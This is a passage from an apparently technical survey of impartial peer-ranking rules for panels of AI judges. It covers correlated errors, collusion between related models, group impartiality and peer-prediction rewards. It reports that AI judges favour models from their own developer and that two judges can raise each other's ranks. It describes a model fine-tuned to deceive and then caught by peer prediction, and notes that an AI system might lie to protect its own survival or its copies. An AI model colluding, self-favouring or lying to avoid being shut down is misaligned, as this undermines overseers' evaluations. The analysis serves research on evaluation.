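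Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. On 1,133 RewardBench pairs, the average correlation between judges was 0.206 and the effective number was 3.51. Judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors than judges with different ones. Judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than other pairs on RewardBench, but more on a second dataset. The effective number on that dataset was 3.36. They also trained two judges from one model with different random seeds, and adding the second to a panel raised the effective number by only 0.11.

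Stronger judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges by the Kish formula.

A low effective number doesn't mean a panel is bad, however. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small ones had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. A designer who picked decisive judges only for their low correlation could end up with worse judges.

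Shared errors also make small leads look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 questions and tested whether the ten judges preferred one set of answers to another. In one subject area, the difference was significant in 79% of the draws when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it treated each question as one observation. On a peer leaderboard such as Agents-as-Peers, the eleven scores each answer receives are not independent either, so tests of a lead should treat each question, not each score, as one observation.

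### What the axioms guarantee when judges share an error

If a shared error leads all the judges to submit the same wrong ranking, a rule that satisfies weak unanimity must return that ranking. Correlation makes identical rankings more likely, so weak unanimity applies more often among similar judges, whose agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct.

Monotonicity has a similar limit. It is defined for a change to one ballot, but Cembrano and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a version in which a model moves up on several ballots at once. If model D pads its answers and every judge likes the padding, D rises on every ballot, and a monotone rule can't move it down, just as it couldn't if D had risen through better reasoning.

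Individual full rank doesn't guarantee how often a model reaches a position. In the monotone rule for four models described earlier, for example, model 3 comes first only if judge 1 ranks itself above model 2 and judge 2 ranks itself above model 1. If the two judges agree about which of them is better, model 3 can't win, even if all four judges submit the same ballot with model 3 at the top. The rule satisfies individual full rank only because judges 1 and 2 disagree in some of the possible profiles.

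### Two judges that trade favours

Errors that judges share affect the quality of the ranking. When two judges' ballots change together, the judges can also raise their own positions, which impartiality is meant to prevent.

Holzman and Moulin have their own impartial method for four models. Each judge sends a 0 or a 1, and a table gives the ranking:

| Messages of A and B | C and D: 0, 0 | C and D: 0, 1 | C and D: 1, 0 | C and D: 1, 1 |
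|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A, B, C, D | A, C, B, D | B, A, C, D | B, C, A, D |
| 0, 1 | D, B, A, C | D, C, B, A | B, A, D, C | B, C, D, A |
| 1, 0 | A, D, C, B | A, D, B, C | D, A, C, B | D, B, A, C |
| 1, 1 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A | C, A, D, B | C, B, D, A |

Changing one judge's message never changes that judge's own position. The messages have no built-in meaning, so a designer can attach any yes-or-no question about the ballot to them. Suppose B sends 1 if it ranks D above A, and D sends 1 if it ranks C above B. Models A and C both send 0. These are the outputs for two possible ballots from B and D:

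| B's ballot | D's ballot | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | A, C, B, D | A, C, B, D |
| D, B, A, C | A, C, B, D | D, C, B, A |
| A, C, B, D | D, B, A, C | A, B, C, D |
| D, B, A, C | D, B, A, C | D, B, A, C |

Neither judge B nor judge D can improve its own rank by changing its ballot, but each can improve the other's. If only B changes its ballot, B stays third and D rises from last to first. If only D changes its ballot, D stays last and B rises from third to second. If both change, B finishes second and D first.

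Two judges can both rise without coordinating. Suppose B and D come from one developer, and an update strengthens their preference for the developer's house style. Both then switch from the first ballot to the second, and both rise. Two copies of one model would do the same whenever that model's preferences changed in this way. The sibling favouritism in the clinical study suggests such shifts are realistic.

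Impartiality even makes it safer for a judge to do favours. Under the Borda rule, a judge that moves a rival from last to first on its ballot may end up ranked below that rival. An impartial rule removes this risk because a judge's ballot can't affect its own position. Olckers and Walsh note that most models of peer ranking assume that people care only about their own prize, although nepotism is common in practice.

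### Group impartiality

Let $G$ be a set of models, such as those from one developer. Write $\sigma_G$ for the ballots from $G$ and $\sigma_{-G}$ for all the others. A rule is group impartial for $G$ if

$$\mathrm{pos}_i\big(f(\sigma_G, \sigma_{-G})\big) = \mathrm{pos}_i\big(f(\sigma_G', \sigma_{-G})\big)$$

for every model $i$ in $G$ and all possible ballots. The table above fails this for the pair B and D.

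An equivalent but simpler condition is that no single ballot from $G$ can move any model in $G$. If it holds, any joint change can be made one ballot at a time without moving any of the group's models. A tester therefore doesn't have to try joint changes. They can replace one ballot, as in the ordinary test, and check the positions of the judge and all its siblings.

*On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* applies the same condition to reviewers' conflicts of interest, which can chain together. Among 489 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2017, shared authors linked 133 into one group. Removing 50 of the 1,417 authors from the reviewer pool reduced the largest group to 18 papers.

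The same remedy could work for AI panels. Suppose a model learned from the outputs of two developers' models and favours both. Counting its ballot would put the two developers in one group. A designer can keep them in separate groups by letting that model compete but ignoring its ballot.

The groups have to be fixed in advance, because no useful rule can protect against every alliance. Suppose a rule were group impartial for every pair of models. Then for any two models $i$ and $j$, $i$'s ballot could not move $j$, because it is one of the pair's ballots. No ballot could move any model, so the ranking would never change.

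A similar limit applies to choosing winners. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies rules that choose winners from agents' nominations of one another, possibly using a lottery. It uses a milder condition, that no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. With twelve candidates and one winner, no such rule can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than one-eleventh of the highest number any candidate receives, while picking a winner at random guarantees one-twelfth.

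### Panels with two or three developers

Group impartiality for known developers is possible, but it is very restrictive if there are only two, X and Y. As shown earlier, a deterministic rule must then assign each developer's models a fixed set of positions, regardless of the profile. If X's three models hold positions 1, 3 and 5, one of them comes first even when all six judges rank Y's three models highest. The ranking can show which of X's models is best, but not whether X's models are better than Y's.

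The result also holds when the ranking is chosen by lottery. Let $p$ be the probability that one of X's models finishes first. X's ballots can't change the chances of any of X's models, so they can't change $p$. Likewise, Y's ballots can't change $1-p$. So $p$ is the same for every profile, as is the corresponding probability for every other position.

The split-half methods described earlier have the same limitation when they keep each developer's models together, because each half then acts like one large developer.

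With three developers, the rule has a little more freedom. If each developer's models fill a block of consecutive positions and the blocks are equal in size, ordering the blocks is the same problem as ranking three models. Either the order never changes, or one developer's block stays fixed and that developer's ballots determine the order of the other two.

### Four developers and four blocks

With four developers, every developer can reach every block. Holzman and Moulin's method works for four groups of equal size. For twelve models, three from each of the developers A, B, C and D, it has these steps:

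1. **Messages:** Each developer's three ballots jointly produce one message, 0 or 1. For instance, the designer can ask a yes-or-no question about each ballot and take the majority answer.
2. **Blocks:** The table for four models puts the developers in order. If the messages are 0, 1, 0 and 0, the order is D, B, A, C. Developer D's models get positions 1 to 3, B's get 4 to 6, A's get 7 to 9 and C's get 10 to 12.
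3. **Positions within a block:** The nine ballots from the other developers order the three models in each block, for example by Borda points.

The method is group impartial for each developer. Developer A's message can't change the position of A's block, and A's ballots aren't used to order the models inside it. In the earlier example, B and D could trade favours as separate judges, but they can't if they belong to the same group, because they then send one message together.

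The third step uses nine ballots, far more than the rule with three decisive judges does. The comparison between developers is much cruder. It rests on four yes-or-no messages, and the table can't produce every order.

The blocks themselves cause the larger error. Suppose the four developers are equally good and have three models each, and the true order is A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2 and so on, where A1 is A's best model. Even if the blocks come out in the order A, B, C, D, model D1 finishes tenth instead of fourth, and A3 finishes third instead of ninth.

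Whether blocks or interlaced halves do better depends on how the developers' models are spread. The table below shows how many of the 66 pairs are in the wrong order, assuming that the judges order the models correctly within each block or half and that the blocks are in the best order. The last column averages over all the ways to put two developers in each half and choose which half goes first.

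| True order | Four blocks | Two interlaced halves |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer's best model, then every second-best, then every third-best | 18 | 4 |
| All of A's models, then all of B's, C's and D's | 0 | 12 |

Most developers enter a strong model and a cheaper one, which is closer to the first row, so interlacing seems the better choice. It also avoids the risk of ordering the blocks badly on the basis of four crude messages.

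Real panels rarely have four developers with equal numbers of models. In Agents-as-Peers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have two models each. A designer could add one unrelated model to each pair and put the remaining three models in a fourth block. The rule would still be group impartial for each developer, but the unrelated model in OpenAI's block would move up and down the ranking with OpenAI's models. Holzman and Moulin say that the procedure can be adapted to any number of models, as long as there are at least four.

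Grouping by developer also doesn't correct shared errors. It limits related models' influence on one another's positions, but models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, and those mistakes still affect the ranking of every block.

### Alliances that nobody has listed

Developers B and D can still trade favours under the four-group method, because it orders the blocks using the same table as the earlier example. If the designer suspects an alliance, they can treat B and D as one group, but the tighter limits for three groups then apply.

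The designer has to know about the alliance first. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) shows how much this knowledge matters. In its model, a planner wants to give a prize to someone who deserves it. All the participants know who does, but the planner doesn't. Each participant wants above all to win, and otherwise wants friends to win and enemies to lose.

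If the planner doesn't know who is friends or enemies with whom, and there are at least four participants, no rule can both make honesty the best strategy for everyone and always choose a deserving winner. The proof for four participants compares two situations:

- In the first, only A deserves the prize, and A and B are enemies.
- In the second, only D deserves it, and C and D are enemies.

All the other relationships are neutral. If everyone reports honestly in the first situation, A wins for certain. If A instead submits the report it would make in the second situation, it still wins, because its report can't change its own chance. If B then switches in the same way, A must still win, because otherwise B would have lied to hurt its enemy.

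The same argument applies to the second situation, where D wins for certain if everyone reports honestly. When D and then C switch to their reports from the first situation, D must still win. Both arguments end with the same four reports, so A and D would both have to win for certain.

A planner who knows the relationships between participants can do better. One of Bloch and colleagues' rules counts each participant's opinions only of those it is neutral towards. The rule works if every pair of participants has at least one judge who is neutral towards both. If AI models favour only their own developer's models, three developers are enough to meet this condition.

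The positive result assumes that every judge knows who deserves to win, but the studies of shared errors contradict this. The impossibility result is harder to dismiss because it holds even when judges are perfectly informed. Developers' names are public, but a model may also favour another company's model because it learned from that model's outputs.

A designer can look for such ties by checking whether one judge consistently places another model higher than the rest of the panel does. This check should use ballots from an earlier round. If the current ballots determined the groups, a judge could use its ballot to change the grouping and thereby its own position. A designer can also weight the votes to correct for correlated errors, and the rule stays impartial if the weights are estimated on separate questions with known answers and fixed before the contest. The gain from weighting may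 be small, though. In *Nine Judges*, established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

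## Choosing between an impartial ranking, outside judges and a winner-only rule

With a dozen models, impartial ranking rules either ignore most of the ballots or put some models in the wrong place by design. Whether that is acceptable depends on how people will use the result. A company choosing a model for a product needs only a winner, and one planning its own tests needs only a shortlist. It is mainly leaderboards that need all twelve positions.

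The choice also depends on who gains from a false ballot. If a research group ranks models for its own use and no developer trains on the result, an ordinary Kemeny ranking of all the ballots may be good enough. Self-preference can still change a model's place, but the ballot-replacement test can reveal places that depend on one ballot. On a public leaderboard, a higher place can bring in customers, so developers have a reason to train their models to move up the ranking.

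An organiser may need only a few of the judges, as long as those few are good. At the error correlation measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, three judges provide about three-quarters as much information as twelve.

### Judges that do not compete

If none of the judges is a contestant, every merging rule is impartial, because no contestant can affect its own rank by voting. The organiser can then use Borda or Kemeny, which both satisfy unanimity. No impartial rule satisfies unanimity when the contestants judge one another.

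Using only outside judges means giving up the contestants' own judgment, and a panel of the twelve leading models may include nearly every strong judge. In *Decentralized Arena* (2026), 66 models evaluated one another, and the result had a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments. An organiser could withdraw three of the twelve models and use them only as judges, as *K-Bench* did with its one neutral judge, but those three would not be ranked.

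A judge that doesn't compete may still have the same developer as a contestant. Ignoring its verdicts on that developer's models would not be enough, because it could still help them by marking down their rivals. The organiser would have to choose judges from developers with no models in the contest.

Even then, the choice of judge can decide the ranking. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five newer models judge 4,000 pairs of answers on which LMArena's users had already voted. The answers came from nine systems, and the users had a statistically clear preference in 23 of the 36 possible pairs of systems.

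| Judge | Pairs ordered differently from the users' ranking | Clear preferences that matched the users' |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 4 | 20 of 21 |

Two of the small, cheap models came closest to the ranking by LMArena's users. This shows that their judgments better match those users' preferences, not that their judgments are more accurate.

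Collecting more verdicts doesn't make a poor judge reliable. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the users' preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs. Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested.

Outside judges also share errors. Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the answer pairs where none of them called a tie, compared with 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Each pair had only one human vote, so some of these cases probably reflect an eccentric user rather than a shared error.

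Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own developers. Haiku did the opposite, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its own developer, OpenAI. A judge with no commercial tie to a contestant can therefore still be biased. It is safest to test candidate judges on comparisons that have human votes or known answers, and to fix the panel before the contest starts.

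An outside judge may also care about the whole ranking, in which case Eberl and Lederer's impossibility theorem applies to that judge as to any other voter.

### Choosing only a winner

For a single winner, impartiality requires only that a model's ballot cannot change whether that model wins. Suppose each model nominates one other model, such as the one it ranks highest among its rivals. Choosing the model with the most nominations is not impartial. For example, if every model has one nomination and A wins the tie-break, A can make itself lose by switching its nomination to a different rival, which then wins with two.

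Holzman and Moulin repair this with a rule called *plurality with default*:

1. Choose a default model in advance and ignore its vote.
2. Compare the nominations of every two models, leaving out the votes of both.
3. If one model other than the default beats every rival in these comparisons, it wins. Otherwise, the default wins.

The rule is impartial, but gaining a nomination can make the default lose. Suppose E is the default among five models, A and C nominate B, and B and D nominate A. Without their own votes, A and B have one nomination each, so E wins despite having none. If C switches its nomination from B to E, A beats every other model and wins instead of E.

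Holzman and Moulin prove that no impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a model nominated by all the others wins.

The proof is short for four models. Suppose a rule gave both guarantees. Shuffle the models' names at random before applying it, then restore them afterwards. The resulting lottery keeps both guarantees, stays impartial and treats all models alike. Now compare four sets of nominations:

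| Profile | A nominates | B nominates | C nominates | D nominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | A |
| 2 | C | C | A | A |
| 3 | B | C | A | A |
| 4 | B | A | A | A |

1. In profile 1, the nominations form a cycle, so each model wins with probability 1/4.
2. In profile 2, only A and C have nominations, and their situations are identical. Each wins with probability 1/2.
3. Profile 3 differs from profile 1 only in C's vote, so C's probability is still 1/4. It differs from profile 2 only in A's vote, so A's is still 1/2. D has no nominations, which leaves 1/4 for B.
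4. Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only in B's vote, so B's probability is still 1/4. But all the others nominate A, so A should win for certain.

With $n$ models, a unanimous favourite wins such a lottery with probability exactly $(n-1)/n$, or 11/12 for a panel of twelve. An organiser can achieve this by drawing one model at random, which names a default winner and cannot win itself. In a panel of twelve, another model wins if it has at least six nominations, not counting the default's vote. Otherwise the default wins. The winner always has at least one nomination, and a unanimous favourite loses only if it is the model drawn. The theorem is therefore only a small restriction in practice for a panel of this size.

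### Shortlists

For a shortlist of $k$ models, each judge can approve any number of rivals. Alon and colleagues choose the shortlist by random partition:

1. Assign each model at random to one of $m$ groups.
2. In each group, count only the approvals that come from other groups.
3. Take the $k/m$ models with the most approvals from each group, with a random draw to settle any remainder.

A model's approvals only affect other groups, so they can't change whether it makes the shortlist. With two groups, the shortlist gets on average at least a quarter as many approvals as the best possible shortlist, because on average half of the approvals for the best models cross between the groups, and the rule's shortlist gets at least half that many. With larger shortlists and more groups, the guaranteed share approaches 100%.

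As with the two halves that rank each other, this rule becomes group impartial if each developer's models are kept together, which an organiser can do by tossing one coin for each developer. The same argument shows that the rule still guarantees a quarter of the approvals that the best shortlist gets from other developers' models. This protection is worth having, as even small coalitions can matter. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites an analysis of peer-reviewed research grants in which a coalition of two applicants could do significant harm.

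The lottery is necessary because, as Alon and colleagues prove, no deterministic impartial rule for choosing exactly $k$ models can guarantee any fixed share of the approvals, even if it drops only one model. Suppose such a rule existed for twelve models, and consider the profiles in which no model other than L receives approvals. Each of the other eleven either approves of L or doesn't, which gives 2,048 profiles.

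- By relabelling, let L be a model that the rule leaves out when there are no approvals. The rule must include L in the other 2,047 profiles, because any shortlist without L has no approvals.
- Each of the other models is on the shortlist in an even number of profiles. The profiles form pairs that differ only in that model's own vote, and impartiality makes the result for that model the same in both.
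- The total number of places filled is therefore odd. But it must equal $2{,}048 \times k$, which is even.

*Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) shows that the two-group method keeps its guarantee of a quarter when judges give numerical scores and the shortlist has to meet further limits. A company could allow at most one model per developer, or only as many models as its testing budget covers.

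### Starting from a forecast

An organiser usually has some idea of which model will win. *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, by Cembrano and colleagues, uses such a forecast in the selection rule. The forecast could come from experts or from a language model that doesn't vote, so the method can combine an outside judge with the contestants' own votes.

Such a rule is *$\alpha$-consistent* if, when the forecast is correct, the winner's expected number of nominations is at least $\alpha$ times the highest number. It is *$\beta$-robust* if the winner's expected number is at least $\beta$ times the highest, however wrong the forecast is.

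The method builds on an earlier rule that goes through the models in random order and keeps one as the provisional winner. For each new model, the rule counts nominations from the models before it, leaving out the provisional winner's. If that count is at least as high as the number of nominations the provisional winner received from the models before it, the new model replaces the provisional winner. A model's vote counts only when it can no longer affect whether that model wins.

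More of a model's nominations can count if it comes late in the order, so Cembrano and colleagues move the forecast winner towards the end. The parameter $\rho$, between 1/2 and 1, sets how far it moves. For larger shortlists, the rule puts one forecast winner in each of several groups and picks one model from each group.

| Selection | Consistency | Robustness | Best known guarantee without a forecast |
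|---|---|---|---|
| One winner, any number of nominations per judge | $\rho$ | $1-\rho$ | 0.50 |
| One winner, one nomination per judge | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| At most two winners, no lottery | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Up to three winners, $\rho = 1/2$ | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Up to three winners, $\rho = 1$ | 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The rule in the third row looks like the best option. The forecast improves the result without weakening the guarantee, and the rule avoids Alon and colleagues' impossibility result because it may choose one model instead of two.

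All these guarantees concern nominations rather than quality, so if most of the judges overrate the same model, a forecast counts as "correct" when it predicts their mistake.

The paper is partly motivated by AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It cites proposals to have AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned, and to destroy those voted misaligned. Cembrano and colleagues call it naïve to expect a system to report truthfully if doing so lowers its own chances of survival. An impartial rule removes that motive to lie, but a system could still lie to protect copies of itself.

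### Tiers instead of positions

The separate counts described earlier place each model using only the other models' ballots. They fail as a ranking because two models can get the same place, but a leaderboard that allows ties and gaps could still publish the results. It should use average points instead of totals, because leaving out a model's ballot leaves each of its rivals with one fewer judge than that model has.

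In the earlier Borda example with four models, this method puts B first, A second, C third and D fourth. If A submits the ballot D, C, B, A's published place is still second. But B drops to second and C rises to second, so no model is first. A reader who picks from the top of the list might now choose A.

The guarantee therefore applies to the published label, and helps only if readers act on that label rather than on the order of the list. Tiers with pass marks set in advance come closer to this, because neither a model's average score from its peers nor a fixed pass mark depends on the model's own ballot.

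The scoring guide for Agents-as-Peers already has bands, with 7 to 9 meaning mostly correct, 4 to 6 partly correct and 1 to 3 mostly incorrect. These are too broad for tiers, since a human annotator gave 90.3% of 588 answers at least 7. An organiser could set narrower bands using an earlier round. The leaderboard should not publish the averages, because readers would rank the models by them and bring back the original problem.

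### Rewarding good judging separately

None of these methods gives a model a reason to judge carefully. One proposal for allocating telescope time had applicants review one another and gave an advantage to those whose reviews agreed with the rest. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, the proposal's inventors worried that it would favour "conservative mediocrity". In their work on selection with constraints, Cembrano and colleagues object that the most accurate reviewers may not have the best projects. The advantage also breaks impartiality, because applicants' reviews then affect their own chances.

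A reward for judging should therefore not affect the judge's place. It could be a training reward or a separate table of judges. *Peer prediction* is one way to calculate it when nobody knows the right answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models, using it to score answers. It has three roles:

- The **source** is the model whose answer the method is scoring.
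- The **target** is another model that answered the same question.
- The **expert** is a separate model, often a much weaker one, that estimates how likely the target's answer is, before and after seeing the source's.

The source's score is the improvement in the expert's prediction, added up over all targets $t$ and experts $j$:

$$S_s = \sum_{t}\sum_{j}\big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\big]$$

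The source earns $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92, if its answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses about 0.69 if its answer lowers that probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The expert's score is the sum of the two log-probabilities, and it is highest on average when the expert reports what it expects.

If all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers relate to one another, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. This is weaker than impartiality, because it only guarantees that no model gains by lying when the others are honest.

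A second theorem does not assume shared beliefs, but it needs many participants. With twelve, it is uninformative because its upper bound on the gain from lying exceeds the whole range of a participant's average score, even for a yes-or-no question and a guarantee that holds only half the time.

The experiments are more encouraging. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores computed with an expert model of only 135 million parameters. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

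Small experts also did better at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert, unlike a strong one, can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source does it more damage and scores worse.

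The method has clear limits, though. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, its scores correlated with correctness at −0.16, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of that size. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. In one test with four participants, the method rewarded deception once two of them were deceptive. It also takes roughly two to three times as much computing as an ordinary judge.

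An organiser could apply the same formula to ballots, rewarding a judge whose ballot helps an expert predict the other judges' ballots. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this. Shared errors would be a serious problem. If most judges prefer long answers, for example, a judge with the same preference would earn a high score because its ballot helps predict theirs.

### No test on AI judges so far

No published experiment appears to have tested an impartial ranking rule on AI judges' ballots. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* leaves tests on language models' outputs to future work. The closest evidence is Kotturi and colleagues' experiment with human workers.

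Researchers could run a first test without collecting new judgments, because Margalit and colleagues have published their data, including the models' scores for their own answers, which some impartial rules require. On single questions, judges gave both answers the same score in 35% of pairs, so it would be better to average each judge's scores over many questions before turning them into a ballot. Running each rule on the TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores would then show how much impartiality reduces accuracy.

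### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Option | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ranking, and nobody gains from a false ballot | Kemeny on all the ballots | Unanimity, but not impartiality | A judge's bias can move its own model |
| Public leaderboard, with good judges that have no tie to a contestant | Outside judges, with Borda or Kemeny | Impartiality and unanimity | The ranking depends on which judges the organiser picks |
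| Public leaderboard, and only the contestants can judge | Two halves that rank each other, with each developer's models kept together | Group impartiality for each developer | Each half gets fixed positions, however good its models are |
| The same, but without a lottery | One comparison per judge, or three decisive judges | Impartiality, with either monotonicity or weak unanimity | Most ballots have little or no effect |
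| One model to deploy | One nomination per judge, with the forecast winner last in the order | Impartiality, and on average at least half of the highest number of nominations | No information about the other models |
| Shortlist for further tests | Random partition by developer | Group impartiality, and on average a quarter of the best shortlist's approvals from other developers | A strong model can miss out because of the draw |
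| Certifying that models are good enough | Tiers with pass marks set in advance | A model's ballot cannot change its own tier | No order within a tier |
| Judges need a reason to be careful | Peer prediction, with a reward that doesn't affect rank | Honesty is an equilibrium if the judges share prior beliefs | It can reward shared errors and collusion |
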